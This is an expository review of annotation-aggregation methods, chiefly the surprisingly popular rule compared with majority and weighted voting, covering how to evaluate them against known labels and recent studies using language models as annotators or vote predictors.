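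The improvement often came with more false alarms. On a product-classification dataset with three annotators per item, CC-Rasch found 83% of the items with the rarer label, compared with 61% for a majority vote. But its F1 score, which also reflects false alarms, was 0.71, compared with 0.77 for the majority vote. On the Jigsaw dataset, which had about 20 annotators per item, Dawid and Skene's model was better than CC-Rasch on both measures. A team that mainly wants to avoid missing threats might accept the extra false alarms, especially if someone reviews the flagged comments.

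Singer and colleagues also compared CC-Rasch, which uses no gold questions, with methods that use them to estimate annotators' reliability. When the labels were about equally common, a vote weighted by performance on gold questions found the rarer label about as well as CC-Rasch, or better. As one label became rarer, CC-Rasch began to do better. If only one comment in 20 is a threat, 40 randomly chosen gold questions will contain about two threats, which is too few to show who can recognise them. A project looking for experts on a rare label should therefore deliberately include more gold questions with that label.

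*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm designed to reduce the number of votes. It starts with no information about the annotators and estimates their accuracy as labels come in. For each item, it collects labels from two annotators and calculates how likely their answer is to be correct. If the probability is too low, it adds another annotator. On a dataset of weather-related tweets, it reached 88% accuracy with an average of six annotators per item, while a version that used a fixed number needed 12.

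Despite the title, no doctors took part in the tests. Six neural networks labelled the medical images, and Mechanical Turk workers labelled the other two datasets. The algorithm also assumes that annotators make independent mistakes, and stopping early makes this assumption riskier. If the algorithm estimates that two annotators are each right 90% of the time and they agree on one of two labels, it calculates a 98.8% chance that they are correct, so it would stop there with a threshold of 95%. But if 70% of annotators make the same mistake on an item and the algorithm picks two at random, both will make it 49% of the time, and the algorithm will accept the wrong label without asking anyone who would have labelled the item correctly.

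## Checking the overturned labels against known answers

A project can test the surprisingly popular (SP) rule on items whose correct labels are already known. Checking the labels the rule chose when it overturned the majority shows whether it is favoring expert minorities or misinformed ones.

The known labels have to come from something other than a vote, such as a biopsy, a sale price or a ruling by the people who wrote the guidelines. If a project treats the majority's label as the truth, every overturn counts as a mistake. Easy gold questions used to catch careless workers are also a poor test, because the majority gets them right and the SP rule can only introduce errors.

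### Counting rescues and regressions

Suppose a project has 1,000 items with known labels and the majority gets 100 of them wrong. The SP rule corrects 60 of those 100. Whether it helps overall depends on the other 900 items, where any label it changes becomes wrong. If it changes 60 of those 900 labels (6.7%), overall accuracy stays the same.

In general, if the majority is wrong on a share *e* of items and the rule rescues a share *r* of those, the highest regression rate it can afford is *r* × *e*/(1 − *e*). This limit falls quickly as the majority gets better:

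| Items the majority gets wrong | Rescues per 1,000 items if the rule corrects 60% of them | Correct labels it can spoil before it does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 60% |
| 30% | 180 | 26% |
| 10% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 30 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 12 | 1.2% |

Overall accuracy reflects only the difbetween rescues and regressions. On 1,000 items, a rule that makes 5 rescues and no regressions raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%, and so does a rule that makes 60 rescues and 55 regressions. The second rule is riskier to apply automatically because it changes many more labels for the same gain. But it is much more useful to a project that has someone to review the overturned labels. If a reviewer rejected all 55 regressions and kept the 60 rescues, accuracy would rise to 96%, while reviewing the first rule's five overturns would add nothing.

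It also helps to count changes from "malignant" to "benign" separately from changes in the other direction. If the rule changes 70 lesions from "malignant" to "benign" and is right about 60 of them, it removes a net 50 errors but leaves ten malignant lesions labeled benign. With three or more labels, an overturn can also replace one wrong label with another, which is neither a rescue nor a regression.

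### The original studies

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on four kinds of question with known answers:

| Study | Respondents | Items | Result for the SP rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 116 people in three separate groups | 50, given to each group | 48% fewer errors than a majority vote |
| General knowledge | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 80 | 14% fewer errors |
| Skin lesions | 25 dermatologists | 80 | Better agreement with biopsies than a majority vote |
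| Art prices | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT students | 90, given to both groups | Share of votes needed for "expensive" fell from 50% to about 25% |

The dermatologists had an average of 10.5 years of experience. One group saw 40 benign and 20 malignant lesions, and the other saw the reverse. Malignant lesions were probably far more common than in an ordinary clinic, so a rule that leans towards "benign" or "malignant" would have a different effect there.

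In the art study, 14 of the 20 professionals but only 5 of the 20 students gave significantly higher estimates to more expensive works. The SP rule removed both groups' bias towards low prices and distinguished cheap from expensive works about as well as the best individuals in each group. Lowering the threshold to 25% by hand might have worked nearly as well, but choosing that number would have required known prices, which the SP rule doesn't need because it derives the threshold from the predictions.

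Across 490 pooled items, surprisingly popular voting made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote (p < 0.0005). But those items contain only 300 different questions, because three groups answered the same capitals questions and two groups priced the same artworks. The significance test treats all 490 items as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

Three of the studies also asked how confident people were. On these items, Prelec and colleagues report that surprisingly popular voting made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. They also report 22.2% fewer errors than a "maximum confidence" rule, which picks the answer whose supporters are most confident on average, but this difference was not statistically significant (p < 0.13).

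The 2017 paper reports these figures as covering 290 items, but the three studies had 50, 80 and 80 items, which makes 210. McCoy's thesis gives 210, with reductions of 30.8%, 21.1% and 22.2%, the last still not significant (p = 0.07). The thesis figures are probably right. *Better wisdom from crowds*, a 2017 news article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, describes the comparisons with confidence-based methods as if they covered every subject in the paper, including art.

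### Questions that mislead the majority

The capitals test suited the SP rule unusually well. Each statement gave the state's largest city as its capital, which is correct for only 17 of the 50 states. The other 33 statements were all likely to mislead people in the same way.

McCoy compared the three groups and found that a majority vote got a number of states wrong in all three. The SP rule got a few states wrong in each group, but not the same ones from group to group. This suggests that the majority's errors came from shared misconceptions, which recruiting more people would not fix, while some of the SP rule's errors were due to chance and might disappear in a larger crowd.

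Other researchers have since repeated the test. Wilkening and colleagues gave the capitals questions to 89 people, in what Peker describes as a replication of the 2017 study. They also used 500 school science statements, apparently the same ones that Martinie and colleagues gave to Mechanical Turk workers. A later reanalysis of both datasets counted the wrong labels from each method:

| Questions | Number | Majority vote | Maximum confidence | SP rule |
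|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, largest city is the capital | 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Capitals, largest city is not the capital | 33 | 24 | 11 | 6 |
| Science, grades 1–2 | 100 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Science, grades 3–5 | 100 | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Science, grades 6–8 | 100 | 29 | 20 | 15 |
| Science, grades 9–10 | 100 | 35 | 27 | 25 |
| Science, grades 11–12 | 100 | 32 | 29 | 27 |

These results are the strongest independent evidence for the rule. It cut the number of errors from 24 to 7 on the capitals, and from 114 to 81 (29%) on the science statements. The difference on the science statements is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case for the test, where the two methods never got the same statement wrong, the rule would have corrected 114 errors and introduced 81, and a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.02.

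The science result makes it less likely that the trivia result was weak because the workers were paid, since the science study also used paid workers and its reduction was twice as large. But the science study had better conditions than most annotation projects. Each statement received about 90 answers, and Martinie and colleagues excluded 41 people who admitted to cheating, as well as any answer in which a worker's vote contradicted their own stated probability.

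Most annotation projects resemble the top of the science table more than the bottom. In the first two science levels combined, the majority was wrong on 18 of 200 statements, or 9%, which is close to the 10% in the example of 1,000 items. The SP rule was wrong on 14. Those totals require at least five rescues and one regression, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The maximum confidence rule was also wrong on 14, and it needs only a confidence rating from each annotator instead of a prediction about everyone else.

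The SP rule did slightly worse than the majority where the majority was right 97% of the time. The majority also labelled all 17 capitals correctly, and the SP rule changed one of those labels to a wrong one. That is a regression rate of 5.9%, just below the 6.7% limit in the example, but with only 17 items the true rate could be anything from under 1% to nearly 30%.

The rule therefore seems worth using on items that a project's team already suspects are misleading, such as comments that fall under a confusing clause. There is much weaker evidence that it improves a whole dataset of mostly easy items.

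### Cohen's kappa

When one label is much more common than the other, a method can score well by nearly always choosing the common one. Someone who answered "false" to every capitals question would be right 66% of the time without knowing any geography. In the replication, the majority was right only 52% of the time, a lower accuracy than always answering "false" would give.

Cohen's kappa corrects for such lucky agreement. It is

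κ = (*A* − *B*)/(1 − *B*),

where *A* is the method's accuracy and *B* is the accuracy it would get by chance if it gave each answer equally often but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the known answers, and 0 means no better than chance. (The Fleiss' kappa in the study of hateful posts works similarly, but measures how well annotators agree with each other.)

In the replication, the majority answered "true" 41 times and "false" 9 times. The correct answer was "true" 17 times and "false" 33 times. By chance, the majority would have been right on

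0.82 × 0.34 + 0.18 × 0.66 = 39.8%

of the questions, so its kappa is (0.52 − 0.398)/(1 − 0.398) = 0.20. The same calculation for the other methods gives:

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| Majority vote | 52% | 40% | 0.20 |
| SP rule | 86% | 52% | 0.71 |

Kappa shows that the majority knew something about state capitals, whereas always answering "false" takes no knowledge. Prelec and colleagues used kappa to compare methods within each study, and the SP rule had the highest kappa in all seven. Two other measures that allow for unbalanced answers gave similar rankings.

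Kappa, or a similar measure, is better than accuracy for testing whether a method can recognise a rare label. If 5% of comments are threats, a method that labels every comment "no threat" has 95% accuracy but a kappa of 0.

Kappas from different datasets are hard to compare, though. A method that correctly labels 90% of threats and 90% of harmless comments has a kappa of 0.80 if half the comments are threats. If only 5% are threats, its kappa falls to 0.43, even though its accuracy on each type is the same. Kappa also doesn't show how many correct labels a method changed to wrong ones, so it can't replace the counts of rescues and regressions.

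### How many labels to check

A small test can easily miss a real improvement. In simulated studies by Prelec and colleagues, for example, the SP rule's advantage was significant only about 40% of the time. Individuals in such simulations were right 75% of the time and the majority 86%, so the rule had only about seven majority errors to correct in 50 questions.

In the sign test they used on their real data, a rule with no regressions needs at least six rescues to reach the usual 5% significance level. With one regression it needs eight, and with five it needs 15. If the majority gets only five of 50 ordinary items wrong, the SP rule can make at most five rescues, so the test could not reach significance even if the rule labelled every item correctly. Rutchick and colleagues had this problem with 110 election races and moved their planned significance tests to a supplement because of their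 "extremely low sensitivity".

Suppose that in the example of 1,000 items, the rule corrects 60 of the 100 wrong labels but changes 27 (3%) of the 900 correct labels to wrong ones. This would reduce errors from 100 to 67, a worthwhile improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a project would need known labels for about 620 randomly chosen items.

The project can check fewer items by running both methods on the whole dataset and asking a reviewer to label only a random sample of the overturned items. Items where the SP rule and the majority agree don't affect which method is better. In this example, about 55 overturned items would be enough for the same 80% chance.

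The reviewer shouldn't know which method produced each label or how many annotators chose it, since a large majority is hard to ignore. Mixing in some items where the two methods agree makes it harder for the reviewer to guess why an item was included. Those items also give a rough estimate of how many errors the methods share, which can't be estimated from the overturned items alone.

A project should also check overturned narrow majorities separately from overturned large ones. In the simulations, a majority of 55% was not much better than chance, while a majority of 90% was right about 90% of the time. Near-unanimous majorities are probably more reliable than that in ordinary annotation, so the rule may be safe for close votes but harmful for larger majorities. If the project uses the results to choose a minimum margin or to limit the rule to close votes, it should test that choice on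 a fresh sample, because the choice will partly reflect chance patterns in the first one.

### Few tests on medical and content labels

Outside the 2017 paper, most tests of the SP rule have used general facts, rankings, or forecasts of sports and elections. Hosseini and colleagues wrote in 2026 that public datasets with predictions of other people's votes "remain extremely limited", and that earlier tests relied on simulations or small samples. In the most favourable format in their own ranking dataset, workers picked three of five items and predicted a full ranking. Adding the predictions raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.41 to 0.92 under the Maximin voting rule. That is a large improvement, but ordering countries by population is a very different task from deciding whether a comment is a threat.

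For medical labels, the study of 25 dermatologists still seems to be the main evidence. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* tested other ways to improve on a majority vote, using decisions that people made in an app. A simple vote was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Selecting the people who had done best on training images and giving more weight to the more accurate ones added another three to four percentage points.

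A project with enough known answers to test the SP rule could instead use them to weight its annotators' votes, which is a serious alternative because it doesn't require asking for predictions. The two methods may correct different mistakes, since an annotator who does well on ordinary images may still not recognise an unusual lesion. A fair test would compare the SP rule with a weighted vote as well as a simple majority.

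No published study appears to have tested the SP rule on toxic comments, hate speech or other content labels with independently established answers. A platform could run such a test fairly cheaply by taking comments its policy team has already ruled on and asking annotators who haven't seen the rulings to vote and predict how others will vote. The test would need to include ordinary comments as well as disputed ones, because disputed comments alone would show how many wrong labels the rule can correct but not how many correct labels it would overturn in everyday use.

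## Language models in place of human annotators

Many projects now use several language models to label data instead of hiring people. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) recommend having 10 to 15 models label each text and choosing the label by plain majority vote. With 11 models, this worked best for sorting encyclopedia entries by subject, where the result almost always matched the human labels. But a majority of models, like a majority of people, can make the same mistake.

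### Estimating predictions from agreement

Models can label thousands of items cheaply, so a project can use their answers to estimate what each model would predict about the others, instead of asking for predictions. If models X and Y give the same answer to 80% of questions with two options, then when Y answers A, there is an 80% chance that X does too. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (October 2025, revised May 2026), Ai, Pan and colleagues estimate every prediction this way. They use the models' answers to a question to calculate how many votes to expect for each option, and the surprisingly popular (SP) rule picks the option that exceeds its expected votes by the most. This method requires many questions but no known answers.

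With two options, the calculation reduces to a weighted vote. A pair's excess agreement is 0 if the two models agree half the time, as two coin-tossers would, and 1 if they always agree. If *m* is a model's average excess agreement with the others, its vote has a weight of

- 1 − *m* under the SP rule
- 1 in a majority vote
- 1 + *m* under inverse surprising popularity, the rule that Ai and colleagues propose instead.

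The inverse rule reverses the SP rule's correction by using the predictions that would follow if each model had given a different answer. If models make independent mistakes, those that often agree with the others tend to be accurate. The inverse rule gives these models more weight, rather than less as the SP rule does.

### The four-model example and the simulation

In an example by Ai and colleagues, two of four models are always right and the other two guess between two options. The two reliable models always agree, and every other pair agrees half the time.

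| | SP rule | Majority vote | Inverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each reliable model | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Weight of each guessing model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice when both guessers are wrong | Wrong answer | Coin toss | Correct answer |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |

They also simulated 10,000 two-option questions with models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The SP rule was right on 79.9% of questions, a majority vote on 85.1% and the inverse rule on 90.5%. Always using the best model's answer was right on 90.3%.

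With these accuracies, no single model has enough weight to outvote the other three under any of the rules, so the rules differ only when the models split two against two, which happens on about 21% of questions. In these ties, a majority vote picks a side at random. The inverse rule picks the correct side about 74% of the time, and the SP rule always picks the side opposite to the inverse rule's choice. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether either rule can correct a wrong majority.

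In another example, four models are always right and five guess. If all five guessers are wrong, the majority is wrong, but the four reliable models have a combined weight of 5.5 under the inverse rule, so their answer wins. These four are a kind of expert minority, but they are reliable on every question, which is the pattern the multi-item reliability models are also designed to detect.

### What the theorem compares

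Ai and colleagues prove that, "in expectation", the inverse rule outperforms a majority vote, which outperforms the SP rule. They compare the correct label's expected margin, which is the number of votes it receives minus the number that the method subtracts. In the four-model example, the margin is 1.33 votes for the inverse rule, 1 for a majority vote and 0.67 for the SP rule.

A larger margin doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy. Suppose that five models are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. The three methods have expected margins of 2.04, 1.5 and 0.96 votes, but each gives all five models equal weight, so all three methods choose the same label every time.

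The theorem also assumes that each model does at least as well as guessing. Ai and colleagues extend it to questions of varying difficulty, but even the hardest questions only reduce a model to guessing, as in GLAD. The theorem therefore doesn't cover misleading questions.

Finally, the method shuffles the options before estimating agreement, so that each position is equally likely to be correct. The aim is to make a model's errors symmetric, but this also removes information that the SP rule could use. Suppose that 30% of comments contain a threat, and that many models with independent errors each flag 40% of the threats and 5% of the other comments. A majority vote would miss every threat. If the project keeps the labels "threat" and "no threat" as they are, the agreement rates imply that a model that flags a comment should expect 32% of the others to flag it, and a model that doesn't should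 expect 12%. The SP rule then gets both kinds of comment right:

| | Share of models that flag it | Average prediction, original labels | Average prediction, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 40% | 20% | 44% |
| Other comment | 5% | 13% | 24% |

After shuffling, the SP rule misses the threats too. So does the inverse rule, because it reduces to a majority vote when all the models are equally reliable, as they are here. Ai and colleagues prove that shuffling does no harm in the worst case, but only if each model's accuracy is the same whichever label is correct. That condition fails here, because the models are right on 40% of threats and 95% of other comments.

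Shuffling also favours majority voting. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) show in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* that no method can beat a majority vote when two labels are equally common and all annotators are equally reliable and better than chance. If each annotator is wrong 30% of the time on each label, this remains true until the rarer label falls to 30% of the items.

Keeping the original labels can correct a general tendency to underuse the label "threat", but not a misconception about a single question. Suppose two-thirds of a group of equally reliable models answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and any two of the models agree on 75% of questions. Models that answer "yes" then predict 75% "yes" votes and the others predict 25%, for an average of 58%. The actual share is 67%, so the SP rule wrongly selects "yes". The ideal human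 voters predicted 81% because they knew how well known Philadelphia is, which can't be inferred from agreement rates averaged over many questions.

The theorem is therefore not evidence against the SP rule in the human case, where an expert minority knows the answer to one question and people's predictions concern that question. Language models can have the same kind of misconception. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds that they tend to choose popular answers in multiple-choice questions, and a popular answer remains popular when it moves from position A to position C.

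### Results on real datasets

Ai and colleagues tested the methods on UltraFeedback, where a model chooses the better of two chatbot replies, and MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. These results are for GPT-4o and three smaller models, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4:

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | Hard MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 17.2% |
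| SP rule | 72.3% | 88.3% | – |
| Inverse rule | 73.3% | 90.0% | 18.7% |
| Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | 73.7% | 90.4% | 24.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | – |

The inverse rule gained about one percentage point over a majority vote on UltraFeedback and 0.7 points on MMLU. With tens of thousands of questions, these gains are too large to be due to chance, but on MMLU the best model alone would have done better. UltraFeedback's reference labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so "accuracy" there means agreement with GPT-4 and doesn't show that a subjective label has a correct answer.

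The hard subset contains the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. A majority vote can be right on such a question only if the other two models are both right and the tie-break favours them. Majority voting's 17.2% accuracy therefore implies that about 34% of the subset were such ties. Weighting votes by estimated accuracy raised the score to 24.8%, which is still no better than guessing among four options. The gain of 7.6 points, or about 1,050 questions, is roughly nine-tenths of the method's net gain on all of MMLU, so most of its benefit seems to come from breaking ties.

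The theorem's ranking didn't always hold. Ai and colleagues tested 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, and the SP rule beat a majority vote in 15 of them on UltraFeedback but in none on MMLU. According to the formula, the SP and inverse rules should pick opposite answers in a two-against-two tie, so one should gain what the other loses. But when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4o, both beat a majority vote on UltraFeedback, scoring 70.75% and 70.78% compared with 68.0%.

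This is probably because weaker models tend to choose the option in a particular position. On a third dataset, of health records, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76% of the time. Shuffling the replies doesn't remove this bias. If several models choose the first option too often, both rules favour the second in a tie because the first was expected to get more votes. The SP rule corrects human crowds in much the same way, though their bias is towards familiar answers.

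### When models share mistakes

The weighted-vote method did best because it estimates each model's accuracy from how often the models agree. Suppose that, on two-option questions, model A agrees with B 62% of the time and with C 66%, and B agrees with C 74%. If their mistakes are independent, the only accuracies above one half that fit are 70% for A, 80% for B and 90% for C. A project can then weight each vote by the logarithm of the model's odds of being right, as the multi-item reliability models do. Ai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other way of combining the answers is more accurate.

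But the estimates can be badly wrong if models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time, and two of them always give identical answers. The same calculation estimates the accuracy of the identical pair at 100% and that of the third model at 58%. Still, Ai and colleagues found that their methods beat a majority vote when they combined two models from each of two families, so moderate overlap doesn't necessarily make the methods useless.

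Language models' errors can overlap heavily. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in *Consensus is Not Verification*. When several models got a competition mathematics question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs even agreed more often than chance when asked to choose one of four letters after reading a string of random characters, a task where they had no shared knowledge to draw on.

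Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested the SP rule with predictions that the models stated themselves. They asked "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" and drew 25 answers from each model. The 335 questions had two options each and covered common sense, reading, expert knowledge and future events. No way of combining the answers, including the SP rule, was consistently better than a single answer. On future events, every method did about as well as chance.

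Their most striking result is that choosing the *opposite* of the SP answer was right on 80% of 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. (The inverse rule of Ai and colleagues is different, because it keeps the votes and reverses only the correction.) They conclude that surprising popularity indicated a wrong answer. But a majority vote among a single model's answers was right on only 9% to 29% of these questions, so choosing the opposite of the majority would have scored 71% to 91% without any predictions. The 80% therefore mostly reflects how hard the questions were. They state in an appendix that the SP rule made large gains on this set, but individual models ranged from two points worse than a majority vote to five points better, and one question is worth almost three points.

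The models predicted one another's votes well, which may have made the SP rule less useful. The rule relies on voters underestimating support for the correct answer. If models can predict the vote whether or not they know the answer, the actual and predicted shares will differ little, and the sign of the difference will be random. Repeated answers from one model also aren't equivalent to votes from a crowd. Making the sampling more random changed a model's most common answer on only 2.9% of questions.

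Other 2026 papers use such predictions for different purposes. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to guess which option another participant would choose, which gives a single answer rather than a percentage. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward for groups of answers from a model. This can reward uniformity if the weight on predictions is below 1. With a weight of 0.5, if every response in a group gives the same answer and predicts 80% agreement, each earns 0.11 points whether or not the answer is correct.

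### Overriding a vote among sampled answers

The SP rule can select only an answer that at least one respondent gave. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) had three open reasoning models each answer 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times. The majority was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). A perfect method of choosing among the responses would therefore have raised accuracy to at most 87.7%.

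Ma and Zhang replaced the majority's answer only when enough of eight new attempts agreed on a different one, with the required number ranging from five to eight. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write programs and running them worked better, producing 2.6 rescues per 100 cases and no regressions when six of the eight had to agree. Ma and Zhang did not test an SP rule, and their models made no predictions about other answers. Program output is new evidence, whereas the SP rule only reinterprets the votes already cast.

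Help from a more accurate model produced up to nine rescues per 100 cases, but combining the two models was never clearly better than using the more accurate one alone, even when that model was limited to eight responses. A project that plans to combine models should therefore compare the result with its best single model as well as with a majority vote.

The 43% figure doesn't apply directly to labelling. A mathematics question can have any number of possible answers, but a comment either breaks a guideline or doesn't, so if even one response differs from the rest, the correct label is among them. Newer models will also get different questions wrong. The limit still applies when all the responses agree on the wrong label.

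### Models as predictors of human votes

A project could also keep its human annotators and have a language model predict their votes. This would avoid paying people for predictions.

Several studies ask models for such predictions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) has a model state what percentage of a demographic group would choose each answer to a survey question. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compares one direct request for all the percentages with 20 requests that each simulate a single person. For its 1,680 combinations of question and group, the direct method took 1,680 requests, compared with 33,600 for the simulations.

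Language models cannot yet dependably predict how common each answer is. A researcher can read a model's estimate from the percentages it states or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) shows that the two can differ even on which answer is most common. Researchers could instead ask models to label the items and use the spread of their labels, but this may not be a reliable substitute. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites evidence that the spread only partly matches human disagreement.

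Better predictions would not necessarily help, either. In the Philadelphia example, a model that can identify Harrisburg as the capital and accurately estimate how often people get this wrong would predict 67% "yes" votes. The actual and predicted shares would then be equal, and the rule could not select an answer. The most accurate predictor of human votes is therefore a poor choice for the SP rule, which needs predictions from someone who is unsure of the correct answer.

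A more promising approach is to ask the model what percentage of annotators would vote "violation" if the comment broke the guidelines, and what percentage would if it didn't. If the answers are 40% and 10%, and 35% of annotators vote "violation", the votes fit a violation better. McCoy and Prelec said that having these two numbers would make the problem easy, and the model doesn't need to know the correct label to estimate them. But it must predict how people would vote under an assumption that may be false, and surveys of actual opinion can't show how well it does that. A project could test this on comments with known rulings by checking whether the percentage of "violation" votes is close to the first number for real violations and to the second for harmless comments.
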